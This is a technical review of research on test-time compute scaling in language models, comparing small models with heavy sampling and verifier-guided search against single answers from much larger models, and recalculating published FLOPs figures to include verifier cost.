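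The larger model answered each question only once, with greedy decoding, which matters most where the small model does best. At the preprint's R of 0.16, training makes up 95 percent of the larger model's total compute, so letting it answer four times would add only 15 percent to that total, and sixteen times would add 76 percent. If the larger model answered four times, the small model's allowance would rise from 258 to only about 300. Anyone building a large model for light use would let it try a hard question more than once.

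The comparison also assumes that the larger model trains on the same data as the small one. Under the Chinchilla rule, 14 times the training compute would instead go into a model 3.7 times larger, trained on 3.7 times as many tokens. This model would use far less compute per answer than the one in the comparison, and it should also be stronger if the small model already balanced parameters and data efficiently. Repeating the derivation for this model replaces the first M in the formula with its square root. The small model's allowance then drops from 16 to about 5.5 at R = 22, before counting the verifier, but hardly changes at R = 0.16. Snell and colleagues leave this case to later work, and the question of how large a model to train is part of it.

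The small model also had extra training. Its verifier and its revision skill both come from fine-tuning on MATH problems, while the larger model answers as a base model. Snell and colleagues say that the compute for this fine-tuning is negligible next to pretraining, which seems right, but the training itself is a considerable advantage. Sampling alone was not enough. In an added experiment, they replaced the verifier with majority voting over ordinary samples from PaLM 2-S*, and the small model generally lost to the larger one. Majority voting over the fine-tuned revision model still won on easy and medium questions. The verifier did not have to be excellent, because the original generator also won on those questions when they reversed 20 percent of the verifier's scores at random, as long as the inference load was light.

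Task-specific training may be less necessary with stronger generators. In *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), one model samples several answers, checks each, corrects those it judges wrong, and then votes. With models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this improved accuracy by up to 10.9 percent over the alternatives tested, with no extra training. *SETS* measures compute mainly in output tokens, which leaves out the earlier attempts and critiques that the model rereads at each correction.

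### Judging difficulty without 2,048 samples

Most later work on allocation tries to remove the cost of estimating difficulty, and often varies the amount of compute as well as the method. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this by putting a price on samples. Each question may get 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers, followed by majority voting. For each question the best number is the one that maximizes

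accuracy − λ × number of answers

where λ is the price of one answer. Suppose λ is 0.02. A question whose accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent with four answers is worth the extra three, because its net value goes from 0.48 to 0.52. One that rises from 98 to 99 percent is not, and neither is one that stays at zero whatever the budget. Raising λ lowers the average number of answers, so a simple search finds the price that fits any budget.

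Computing these choices takes 48 answers per question, but Zhai and colleagues do that only for training questions. They then train a small classifier to predict the choice from easily computed features, such as the question's length and number of fractions. The classifier adds less than 1 percent to inference compute. With Qwen2.5-7B and an average budget of two answers per question, accuracy on 200 MATH questions was 49.1 percent when every question got two answers and 54.1 percent with the classifier.

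The headline gain of 12.8 percent is less reliable. It matches the result for a budget of three answers per question, where the fixed rule could use only two because three was not an option, while the classifier used an average of 2.58. Random allocation that used the full budget scored 51.5 percent and the classifier scored 55.4, a relative gain of 7.6 percent for the classifier. The scores also vary by only about 0.001 between runs with different random seeds. That is very little if each run tested on its own 40 held-out questions, so the scores may include questions the classifier had trained on.

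Other work estimates a question's difficulty from the model itself. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds useful signals in the model's middle layers before the model has written anything. In its experiments, sorting questions into a few difficulty classes worked better than predicting the ideal reasoning length for each one, which supports Snell and colleagues' choice of coarse bins. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar and colleagues train a 1.5B model to begin each response with a single token that selects no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. The responses with less reasoning are more accurate than the long ones, which makes sense if the model is sending the hard questions to the long mode. Overall accuracy stays close to the original model's, so the benefit is that the method saves compute. *CODA* (2026) similarly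 trains 8B models to use fewer tokens on easy questions and more on hard ones.

Another approach is to skip the prediction and react to results. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) draws samples in stages, stops on questions already solved, and moves the remaining budget to the others. It counts a question as solved when at least one response is correct, so its results measure coverage, and using the method in practice requires a reliable way to check answers.

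The hardest questions remain a problem when the check is a PRM. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) uses a PRM to guide both the choice of method and the search. This beats uniform allocation by a wide margin on the first four difficulty levels of MATH-500, but by less on the fifth, where the PRM's scores are less reliable.

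## Llemma 7B against 34B, and the best size for each budget

Snell and colleagues compared one small model with one larger model. Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) varied both model size and selection method within a fixed inference budget.

Their first experiment varies only model size. They fine-tuned five Pythia models, from 410M to 12B parameters, on grade-school word problems, tested them on GSM8K, and chose answers by score-weighted voting. At small budgets the small models make fewer errors, because they can generate many candidates where a large model can generate only one or two. As the budget grows, their error rates level off and the larger models overtake them.

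From these results, Wu and colleagues fitted a rule that links the budget C, in FLOPs per question, to the best parameter count N:

log10(C) = 1.19 log10(N) + 2.03

A budget of 2^44 FLOPs is about 1.76 × 10^13, so log10(C) is 13.25. Subtracting 2.03 and dividing by 1.19 gives 9.42, and 10^9.42 is about 2.7 billion.

| Budget per question | Best size under the rule | Tokens a model of that size can write | Candidates |
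|---|---|---|---|
| 2^41 FLOPs | 0.5B | 2,400 | 14 |
| 2^44 FLOPs | 2.7B | 3,300 | 20 |
| 2^47 FLOPs | 15B | 4,600 | 28 |

The last two columns are my estimates, not the paper's. They assume 2 FLOPs per parameter per token and 165 tokens per solution, which is what the paper's FLOPs imply for other models on GSM8K. By this estimate, most of a larger compute budget goes to a larger model under the rule. From the first row to the last, compute increases 64 times, parameters 33 times, and candidates only twice.

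The 15B figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiment had 12B parameters. The rule may not carry over to other models and tasks. On MATH-500, Llemma 7B, a model specialized for mathematics, stays ahead of Llemma 34B until the 7B model draws 128 candidates, which takes about 5 × 10^14 FLOPs. Under the rule, the best size at that budget is 44B. MATH solutions are longer, at about 280 tokens, but that explains only part of the difference.

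### The limit that voting approaches

Because majority voting converges on a model's most probable answer, accuracy on a benchmark settles at the share of questions for which that answer is right. Wu and colleagues also prove that it gets there exponentially fast. Let δ be the gap in probability between the most probable answer and the runner-up. After n samples, the chance that the runner-up has at least as many votes is at most

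exp(−nδ²/2)

The bound falls below 0.01 percent after 500 samples when the gap is 0.2, but only after 50,000 when the gap is 0.02, so close contests can take many samples to decide.

A second theorem shows that score-weighted voting converges on the answer with the largest product of probability and average verifier score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. Majority voting then converges on the wrong answer. If the verifier's scores average 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.4 for the wrong one, the products are 0.18 and 0.16, so weighted voting converges on the correct answer.

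Wu and colleagues conclude, informally, that weighted voting has a higher limit than majority voting whenever the verifier scores correct solutions higher on average. This isn't guaranteed, because a verifier can be good on average and still overrate the wrong answer to a particular question. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40 percent and a wrong one 30 percent, and the verifier scores them 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.20 and 0.21, so weighted voting picks the wrong answer where majority voting would pick the correct one. In their experiments, weighted voting consistently beat majority voting over independent samples.

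Accuracy can be higher with a few samples than in the limit of very many. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses how accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. Suppose a benchmark's questions each have two possible answers, and the model is right 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 45 percent of the time on the other half. One sample per question scores 67.5 percent and a vote over three scores 69.9, but the limit is 50 percent, because with enough votes the majority is wrong on every question in the second half.

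*Best-of-∞* (2025) proposes sampling only until the majority answer is certain enough, since extra votes stop mattering once the leader is clear. This saves compute but doesn't raise the limit on majority voting's accuracy. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that more varied samples improve coverage but may not raise this limit either. A method has to shift probability towards correct answers to raise it.

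### REBASE

Wu and colleagues try to do this with a tree search called REBASE, short for reward balanced search. To produce N solutions, the generator first writes N different first steps, and a PRM scores each one. The search then shares out the next N steps among these partial solutions. The number of continuations that partial solution j receives is

W_j = round( B × exp(R_j/T) / Σ_k exp(R_k/T) )

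where R_j is its score, B is the number of steps to share out, and T is a "balance temperature", which Wu and colleagues set to 0.1. The same thing happens after every step. Whenever a solution finishes, B falls by one, and the search ends when B reaches zero.

Suppose B is 4 and the four partial solutions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing the scores by a balance temperature of 0.1 and taking exponentials gives the solutions 70, 26, 3.5 and 0.2 percent of the total. Multiplying these shares by 4 gives 2.8, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0. After rounding, the first solution gets three continuations, the second gets one, and the search drops the other two. At a balance temperature of 1, each of the four would get one continuation.

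Beam search would instead extend every survivor equally. Wu and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly returns to promising points in the tree and extends them. It did worse than independent sampling at every budget. It used much of its compute to estimate which branches were worth extending, and it left many solutions unfinished, so there were fewer votes.

REBASE did better than independent sampling with every model. With Llemma 7B on MATH-500, 32 REBASE solutions with weighted voting scored 46.8 percent, while 256 independent solutions scored 45.5. Most of the gain came from the search rather than the final vote. With plain majority voting over 32 solutions, REBASE scored 46.1 percent and independent sampling 41.0. The gain was mostly on the harder MATH problems, levels 3 to 5, and the two methods were about equal on levels 1 and 2.

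The first version of the paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Inference for Problem-Solving with Language Models* (2024), reports larger gains for weaker models: 5.3 points for Mistral 7B, 3.3 for Llemma 7B and 2.6 for Llemma 34B. But the 34B model generated only 8 candidates while the 7B models generated 32, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model strength. On the MBPP programming tasks, REBASE raised the pass rate from 63 to 69.6 percent with 8 candidates, but only from 79 to 81.4 percent with 64.

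### Counting the verifier

The main comparison between the two Llemma models uses weighted voting on MATH-500.

| Generator and method | Candidates | Accuracy | Published FLOPs | FLOPs with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, independent samples | 256 | 45.5% | 10.0 × 10^14 | 58.7 × 10^14 |
| 7B, REBASE | 32 | 46.8% | 1.48 × 10^14 | 8.7 × 10^14 |
| 34B, independent samples | 64 | 46.7% | 12.1 × 10^14 | 24.2 × 10^14 |
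| 34B, REBASE | 32 | 49.2% | 7.08 × 10^14 | 14.2 × 10^14 |

In the published figures, the 7B model with REBASE matches the accuracy of the 34B model with independent samples, using about an eighth of the compute. The 34B model with REBASE is more accurate than either, but uses almost five times as much compute as the 7B model with REBASE.

Every generator in these experiments used the same 34B-parameter PRM as its verifier, and the published FLOPs leave out the verifier's compute. One greedy answer from the 7B model takes 3.92 × 10^12 FLOPs, which is exactly 2 × 7 billion parameters × 280 tokens. The appendix confirms the omission, because it lists the same FLOPs for majority voting, which needs no verifier, as for best-of-N and weighted voting, which need one.

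We calculated the last column of the table by adding the compute for one pass of the 34B verifier over every token that the generator wrote, at 2 FLOPs per parameter. This reduces the 7B model's compute saving over the 34B model with independent samples from 8-fold to 2.8-fold. The 2.8-fold figure assumes that the verifier stores its intermediate results between steps. If it rereads each partial solution from the beginning after every step, the saving disappears for solutions with six or more steps.

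REBASE still uses about one-seventh as much compute as independent sampling with the same 7B generator, because the verifier adds to both in the same proportion. But including the verifier changes the comparison between model sizes. Wu and colleagues report that the 7B model needs about half the FLOPs of the 34B model to reach similar accuracy with the same method. Since the 34B model uses 4.9 times as much compute per candidate, the 7B model must be drawing about 2.4 candidates for each one from the 34B model. With the verifier included, compute per candidate is proportional to 7 + 34 = 41 for the 7B generator and 34 + 34 = 68 for the 34B generator. The 7B model therefore uses about 2.4 × 41 ≈ 100 units of compute for every 68 the 34B model uses, or roughly 1.5 times as much.

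The Pythia rule has the same problem, and it is worse for the smallest models. At a budget of 2^41 FLOPs, the rule picks a generator with 0.5B parameters, and the 34B verifier uses 73 times as much compute to read the candidates as the generator used to write them. Generation and verification together use about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOPs, more than the largest budget in the table of the rule's predictions. At a budget of 2^47 FLOPs, the total is about 4.5 × 10^14, so a 64-fold increase in the budget raises the total compute by less than a factor of three. The rule gives the best generator size when the budget excludes the verifier's compute.

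### Comparisons without the large verifier

Majority voting compares the two models without a verifier. On MATH-500, the harder benchmark, 32 answers from Llemma 7B scored 41.0 percent, while 8 answers from the 34B model scored 39.9 percent and used a fifth more compute. The 7B model's lead was only five or six questions out of 500. On GSM8K, with the same numbers of answers, it was clearly behind, at 80.0 percent against 84.3. Using the large verifier to weight the votes raised the 7B model's GSM8K score by 5.4 points and the 34B model's by only 1.7.

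Another option is a smaller verifier. *ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran REBASE using Mistral 7B with a 7B PRM. On MATH-500 it scored 38.8 percent with 16 candidates, 43.4 with 64 and 42.4 with 256. Wu and colleagues had reached 45.0 percent using Mistral 7B with their 34B PRM and only 32 candidates. The two papers use different balance temperatures, so the verifier may not explain the whole gap, but going from 64 to 256 candidates didn't close it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* includes an experiment with verifiers of only 19M parameters. At that size, counting only the generator's compute is nearly right, but Wu and colleagues' accuracy comes from a verifier about 1,800 times larger.

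Later results for Llemma 34B also weaken the case for the small model. Using REBASE with 16 candidates on MATH-500, Hooper and colleagues got 47.2 percent, and Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reward Barrier*, got 48.0. By the same arithmetic as before, 16 candidates take about 7.1 × 10^14 FLOPs with the verifier included, compared with 8.7 × 10^14 for the 7B model's 46.8 percent. The differences in accuracy are small, but with the verifier counted, the larger model is at least as good on slightly less compute. Hooper and colleagues also found that its accuracy rises to 50.8 percent with 64 candidates and 52.0 with 256.

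One test of REBASE on an untuned model gives little evidence about the method. In *Inference Scaling vs Reasoning*, Abdelhameed and Halim (2024) ran Mistral 7B on 128 GSM8K questions. The model scored 10.94 percent with REBASE and 10.16 percent with a baseline that used nearly five times the FLOPs, a difference of one question. Both scores are far below the 77.9 percent that Wu and colleagues got from a single greedy answer after fine-tuning the same model on mathematics.

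### Memory and time

The 7B generator also loses its memory advantage when paired with the 34B verifier. At two bytes per parameter, the generator needs 14 GB and the verifier 68 GB, for a total of 82 GB. Majority voting with the 34B generator needs only 68 GB.

Hooper and colleagues ran Llemma 34B on one GPU and the 34B verifier on another, and found that REBASE with 256 candidates took much longer than beam search, although the FLOPs were similar. REBASE keeps more distinct branches alive, and each branch has its own stored intermediate results, which the hardware must keep in memory and load at every step. Their own method, which drops branches that repeat one another, shrank the stored results by a factor of 1.8 and answered 1.4 times as many questions per hour without losing accuracy.

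REBASE is also delayed because it can't allocate the next steps until the verifier has scored every branch, so branches that finish a step early must wait for the rest. Zhong and colleagues let the generator start extending finished branches before all the scores arrive. This and related changes made REBASE and similar searches 1.2 to 1.9 times faster.

Tree search also uses much of its compute on nearly identical continuations. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, ran beam search with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and compared continuations of the same partial solution. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same. When the proposed next steps are very similar, their method keeps fewer of them and extends each one less. Across four search methods, including REBASE, this cut token use by up to 90 percent at about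 the same accuracy.

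## Llama 3B against 405B

Wu and colleagues used the same 34B verifier with every generator, so their results can't show how much the choice of verifier matters. Liu, Gao and colleagues varied the verifier in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, a 2025 workshop paper. Their main result is that Llama 3.2 3B, sampling many candidates, beats a single answer from Llama 3.1 405B, which is 135 times larger. By their count, the largest size ratio in earlier work was 23.

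Liu and colleagues tested three Llama models from 1B to 8B and seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B as generators. They used questions from MATH-500 and the much harder AIME24, which consists of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. Each generator had a budget of 4, 16, 64 or 256 candidates per question, to use in best-of-N, beam search, or a grouped beam search that runs several small searches independently.

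The seven verifiers are all PRMs, but they differ in size and in which models wrote the solutions they were trained on. The last column shows how well each guided search with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500.

| Verifier | Size | Source of its training solutions | Search with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 7B | Mistral 7B, tuned for mathematics | Poor |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | 8B | Mistral 7B, tuned for mathematics | Poor |
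| RLHFlow-DeepSeek | 8B | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Poor |
| Skywork | 1.5B and 7B | Llama 2, tuned for mathematics, and Qwen2-Math | Improves with budget |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B and 72B | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Improves with budget |

Search beat best-of-N with the Skywork and Qwen verifiers, but with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow verifiers it usually did worse than best-of-N, and sometimes worse than majority voting. A bad verifier hurts search more than it hurts best-of-N because its scores also decide which partial solutions the generator continues.

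The best method also depends on the generator and the problem. Liu and colleagues call a problem easy for a generator that solves it in at least half of its attempts, hard for one that solves it in less than 10 percent, and medium in between. Snell and colleagues used equal-sized bins, but Liu and colleagues avoid them because Qwen2.5 72B solves 76 percent of the MATH-500 problems in more than 80 percent of its attempts, so most of its bins would hold easy problems.

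| Generator size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7B | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B | Grouped beam search | Grouped beam search | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a small model needs the verifier to guide it at each step, while a large one reasons well enough without that help. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* similarly finds that the best interval between checks depends on the generator, the problem's difficulty and the compute budget.

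### Why verifiers transfer badly

A PRM trained on one model's solutions can learn to reward that model's habits, most clearly solution length, along with correct reasoning. RLHFlow-DeepSeek was trained on solutions averaging 333 tokens, and RLHFlow-Mistral on solutions averaging 237. With the same generator and budget, search with RLHFlow-DeepSeek produced nearly twice as many tokens as search with RLHFlow-Mistral.

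One example asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With RLHFlow-Mistral, Llama 3.1 8B used 890 tokens and answered 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. With RLHFlow-DeepSeek, it used 2,419 tokens and gave the correct answer, 2,220. Both final answers scored 0.81. In another example, two solutions to a puzzle about bags of coins reached the same correct answer, but a 31-token final step scored 0.68 and a 283-token final step scored 0.12.

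The verifiers also make errors unrelated to length. One solution mistakes a shorter side of a right triangle for the hypotenuse, and its wrong answer scores 0.99. Another correctly simplifies √242 to 11√2 and scores 0.46. Liu and colleagues found such errors on MATH, which was used to train the verifiers, as well as on AIME24.

So a mismatch between verifier and generator can't be the whole explanation. None of the seven verifiers was trained on Llama 3's solutions, yet the Skywork and Qwen verifiers guided Llama 3.1 8B well. The two RLHFlow verifiers are fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and they guided it badly. Cleaner training labels may matter as much. Qwen's developers used a language model to remove wrong steps labeled as right. When Liu and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the final answer, accuracy with the 7B Qwen verifier stayed between 87.4 and 87.8 percent. With the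 7B Skywork verifier it ranged from 83.0 to 87.0 percent, and returning the top-scoring candidate always did worse than voting.

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, derive a lower bound on accuracy that depends on how often the generator is right, how far apart the candidates' true rewards are, and how large the verifier's error is on new solutions. If scores can be off by 0.1 in either direction, a solution with a true reward of 0.8 will always outrank one with 0.5 but may lose to one with 0.7. The paper's upper bound on the verifier's error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of training examples. However, it assumes that new solutions come from the same distribution as the training examples, and a different generator violates this assumption.

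Long solutions make the problem worse. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove that dead-end partial solutions become more likely to receive a very high score by chance as the reasoning gets deeper. As a simplified example, suppose each dead-end step has a 2 percent chance of a falsely high score. If a search scores 16 such steps per round, the chance of at least one false high score is 28 percent after one round and 96 percent after ten. To counter this, Joo and Klabjan choose steps that still look good when the scores shift within a plausible range. This improved PRM-guided search by 17 to 35 percent on average, without further training.

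Even a well-matched verifier can be unreliable early in a solution. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) paired Qwen2.5-Math 7B with the 7B verifier from the same family on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also weaker on problem sets that the verifier hadn't trained on. Best-of-8 scored 72.7 percent on average. Beam search reached at most 71.9 percent and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2 percent, and both used far more tokens. Coverage with eight candidates was 79.8 percent, so the verifier passed over a correct answer on about 7 percent of problems.

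These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that the same 7B verifier works well in search. Part of the difference may be that they report results on MATH-500, which resembles the verifier's training data, and allow up to 256 candidates. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) also found that search works better at large budgets, with Monte Carlo tree search doing best, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting.

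Verifiers transfer less well to a new subject than to a new problem set in the same subject. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested the 72B Qwen verifier, the strongest in Liu and colleagues' study, on data analysis. As the beam search budget grew, accuracy fell from 33.6 percent to 30.9 percent, then partly recovered to 32.4 percent. With a verifier trained for data analysis, it rose from 35.3 percent to 38.9 percent.

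One remedy is to train a verifier on solutions from many models. Montgomery and colleagues trained their 1.5B verifier on answers from ten models. It worked best when combined with voting on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. On AIME24, weighted voting scored 85.6 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for best-of-N. Kuang, Wang and colleagues derive a weighted combination of the two signals as the optimal rule in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*.

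### Gains at each size

For each generator, Liu and colleagues report the best strategy they found on MATH-500. The last column is new arithmetic from their scores.

| Generator | One answer | Majority voting | Best strategy | Relative gain over one answer | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 154.6% | 54% |
| Llama 3B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% | 88.9% | 63% |
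| Llama 8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% | 61.8% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 141.8% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 18.5% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 9.5% | 49% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that extra compute helps weak models a lot and strong ones only a little. Relative gains exaggerate the difference, because a model that starts at 83.8 percent accuracy can't improve by more than 19 percent. Across all ten generators, the best strategy removed between 47 and 68 percent of the errors.

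Qwen2.5 7B and 72B finish only four questions apart out of 500, but the 7B model scored 91.0 percent with the 72B verifier and 88.0 percent with a 7B verifier. If both generators use the 72B verifier, the same arithmetic as for the Llemma models gives 79 units of compute per candidate with the small generator and 144 with the large one, so a generator one-tenth the size saves less than half the compute.

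Search helped much less on AIME24. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 13.3 to 36.7 percent with the 72B verifier, while a version of the model trained on a stronger model's reasoning scored 63.3 percent with one answer. Coverage grew a lot with the budget but accuracy only moderately, so the verifiers often failed to pick the correct candidates.

### What the small models beat

The headline comparisons use these scores. The larger models all answer each question once.

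| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B, one answer | 71.4% | 23.3% (7 of 30) |
| Llama 3B, best strategy | 75.6% | 30.0% (9 of 30) |
| Llama 1B, best strategy | 66.2% | 16.7% (5 of 30) |
| Llama 1B, 512 candidates | 72.2% | 10.0% (3 of 30) |
| OpenAI's o1, one answer | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one answer | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, one answer | 92.4% | 63.3% (19 of 30) |
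| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, best strategy | 95.2% | 83.3% (25 of 30) |

The 1B model in the paper's title beats the 405B model by four questions on MATH-500, and only with 512 candidates. On AIME24 it solves fewer than half as many problems as the 405B model. (It also had help from Qwen2.5 32B, which extracted its final answers because the 1B model didn't always format them properly.)

The 3B model's win is firmer on MATH-500, where it leads by 21 questions. On AIME24 it leads by only two. A score near 30 percent on a 30-question test has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a two-question lead, or about seven points, could easily be due to chance.

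A strategy chosen for its score on the test questions will also look somewhat better than it is. Three methods, seven verifiers and four budgets allow up to 84 combinations, before counting the ways to turn step scores into a final choice. Liu and colleagues don't describe splitting the questions to avoid this, as Snell and colleagues did. Their tables also give different scores for the best strategy on MATH-500. The 3B model scores 75.6 percent in the comparison with the 405B model and 78.2 percent in the table of gains, while Qwen2.5 1.5B scores 81.8 and 85.6 percent, respectively. A different verifier might explain the gap, but Liu and colleagues don't name the verifier in either table.

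The 405B model is also a weak baseline in mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B scored 76.8 percent on MATH-500 with one answer per problem and no search, which is higher than both the 405B model's score and the 3B model's headline result. So training for mathematics can matter more than a large difference in size.

The 405B model also got no extra samples. It would need 4.2 more points to tie the 3B model on MATH-500. Majority voting added 16.6 points to Llama 8B and 3.4 points to Qwen2.5 72B, which scored much higher than the 405B model before voting. Sampling a few more answers from the 405B model could therefore plausibly close the gap, but this is untested.

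The 7B model that beats o1 also gets much of its ability from a far larger one. Its developers fine-tuned it on 800,000 reasoning samples from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671B parameters. Search then raised its score on AIME24 from 19 to 25 correct answers, a large gain. But the result doesn't show that a 7B model with more sampling removes the need to train a large model, because this one was trained on a large model's output.

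### The FLOPs table with a verifier

Liu and colleagues report that the 3B model used 3.07 × 10^17 inference FLOPs and the 405B model 4.25 × 10^17. These must be totals for a whole benchmark. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, the 405B figure implies about 525,000 tokens, or about 1,050 per MATH-500 question. The 3B figure implies 51 million tokens, or 102,000 per question, which is consistent with 256 candidates of 400 tokens each.

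That leaves no room for a verifier. If the total included a 7B verifier, the 256 candidates would average only 120 tokens, which is too short for most MATH solutions. Liu and colleagues say they follow Snell and colleagues, whose preprint didn't count the verifier either.

The next table adds one verifier pass over every token the 3B model wrote. The first row comes from the paper. The other rows are new calculations for three verifier sizes, because the paper doesn't specify which verifier was used for the 3B result.

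| Verifier | Total FLOPs, 3B generator | Compared with one answer from 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3.07 × 10^17 | 0.7 times |
| 1.5B | 4.6 × 10^17 | 1.1 times |
| 7B | 1.0 × 10^18 | 2.4 times |
| 72B | 7.7 × 10^18 | 18 times |

Any verifier above about 1.2B parameters eliminates the 3B model's compute saving, and the smallest verifier in the study has 1.5B. A 72B verifier raises total compute to 18 times what the 405B model uses to answer each question once. A 7B verifier that rereads the partial solution after each of ten steps raises it to ten times.

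The small model still takes far less compute to train. Liu and colleagues claim that small models use 100 to 1,000 times fewer total FLOPs, but almost all of that total is pretraining, because the inference figure covers only one run through a benchmark. With a 7B verifier, the 3B model uses about 1.2 × 10^15 more FLOPs per question than the 405B model. At that rate, the extra inference would use up the compute saved in training after about 30 billion questions.

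The paper's other comparison, between the distilled 7B model and DeepSeek-R1, has a bigger problem because it overstates R1's compute. It gives 8.15 × 10^17 inference FLOPs for the 7B model and 4.03 × 10^18 for R1, about five times as many. The R1 figure counts all 671B parameters, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37B of them for each token. Correcting this reduces R1's inference to 2.2 × 10^17 FLOPs, so the 7B model uses almost four times as much compute as R1, even before counting a verifier. The same correction reduces R1's pretraining compute from 79 times that of the 7B model to about four times.

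### Newer models and harder problems

Later experiments have also mostly found that small models gain a lot on MATH-500 and less on harder problems. Red Hat's *reasoning versus inference time scaling* (2025) used particle filtering, which repeatedly drops weak partial solutions and copies promising ones. A 7B model matched OpenAI's o1-preview on MATH-500, but no model in that round of tests matched o1-preview on AIME24. A 32B Qwen model with a 72B verifier then beat it there by one question.

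Search can still help newer small models. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), Qwen3 1.7B without its reasoning mode scored 38.9 on AIME problems using an improved particle filter, beating two models of about the same size that were trained specifically for reasoning. This result isn't evidence about much larger models.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) compared two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model on 50 olympiad-level problems, with one graphics processor and a five-hour limit. With eight attempts per problem and majority voting, the 120B model solved an average of 39.3 problems and the 20B model 31.0. Giving the 20B model 32 attempts per problem reduced its score to 26, because each attempt had less time and the share that succeeded fell from 61 to 52 percent.

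This test fixed time and the number of attempts rather than FLOPs, but matching FLOPs would probably not have changed the result. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The 120B model runs 5.1B parameters for each token and the 20B model runs 3.6B, so the compute for eight attempts by the larger model is enough for only about 11 by the smaller one. Going from three attempts to eight had raised the 20B model's score by less than three problems, so three more attempts would be unlikely to close a gap of eight problems. In models like these, the larger one needs much more memory but only slightly more compute, so matching compute gives the smaller one few extra attempts.

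Large models also benefit from extra compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six frontier models use far more tokens than usual and submit repeated answers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they allowed 10 million tokens per attempt instead of the typical 1 million. Scores there and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, kept rising well past the usual budgets. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

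## Training small models that will be sampled many times

Liu and colleagues compared existing models from other developers, most of which were not designed to be sampled hundreds of times per question. A developer who expects to sample that heavily can choose the model's size and training data to suit. With a fixed training budget, a smaller model can train on more text, and with a fixed inference budget, it can draw more samples.

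*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is an early measurement of how training compute trades against inference compute. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, using AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with a tree search over possible moves. On a 9 × 9 board, training with ten times as much compute cut the search compute needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15. Training with 100 times as much cut it by a factor of about 225, and this rate held until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected search compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and suggests that the difference is that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

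Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, brought inference into the scaling laws for language models (Sardana and Frankle published a first version in 2023). They start from Chinchilla's formula for the prediction error of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other constants come from fitting many training runs. Many pairs of N and D give the same error. Sardana and colleagues pick the pair with the lowest lifetime compute, which is

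6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

The more tokens a model is expected to process, the more it makes sense to train a smaller model on more data, because inference compute depends on model size but not on the amount of training data. For example, a developer who wants the quality of a 30B Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10^13 tokens can reduce total training and inference compute by 28 percent by training a 13.6B model on 2.84 times as much data.

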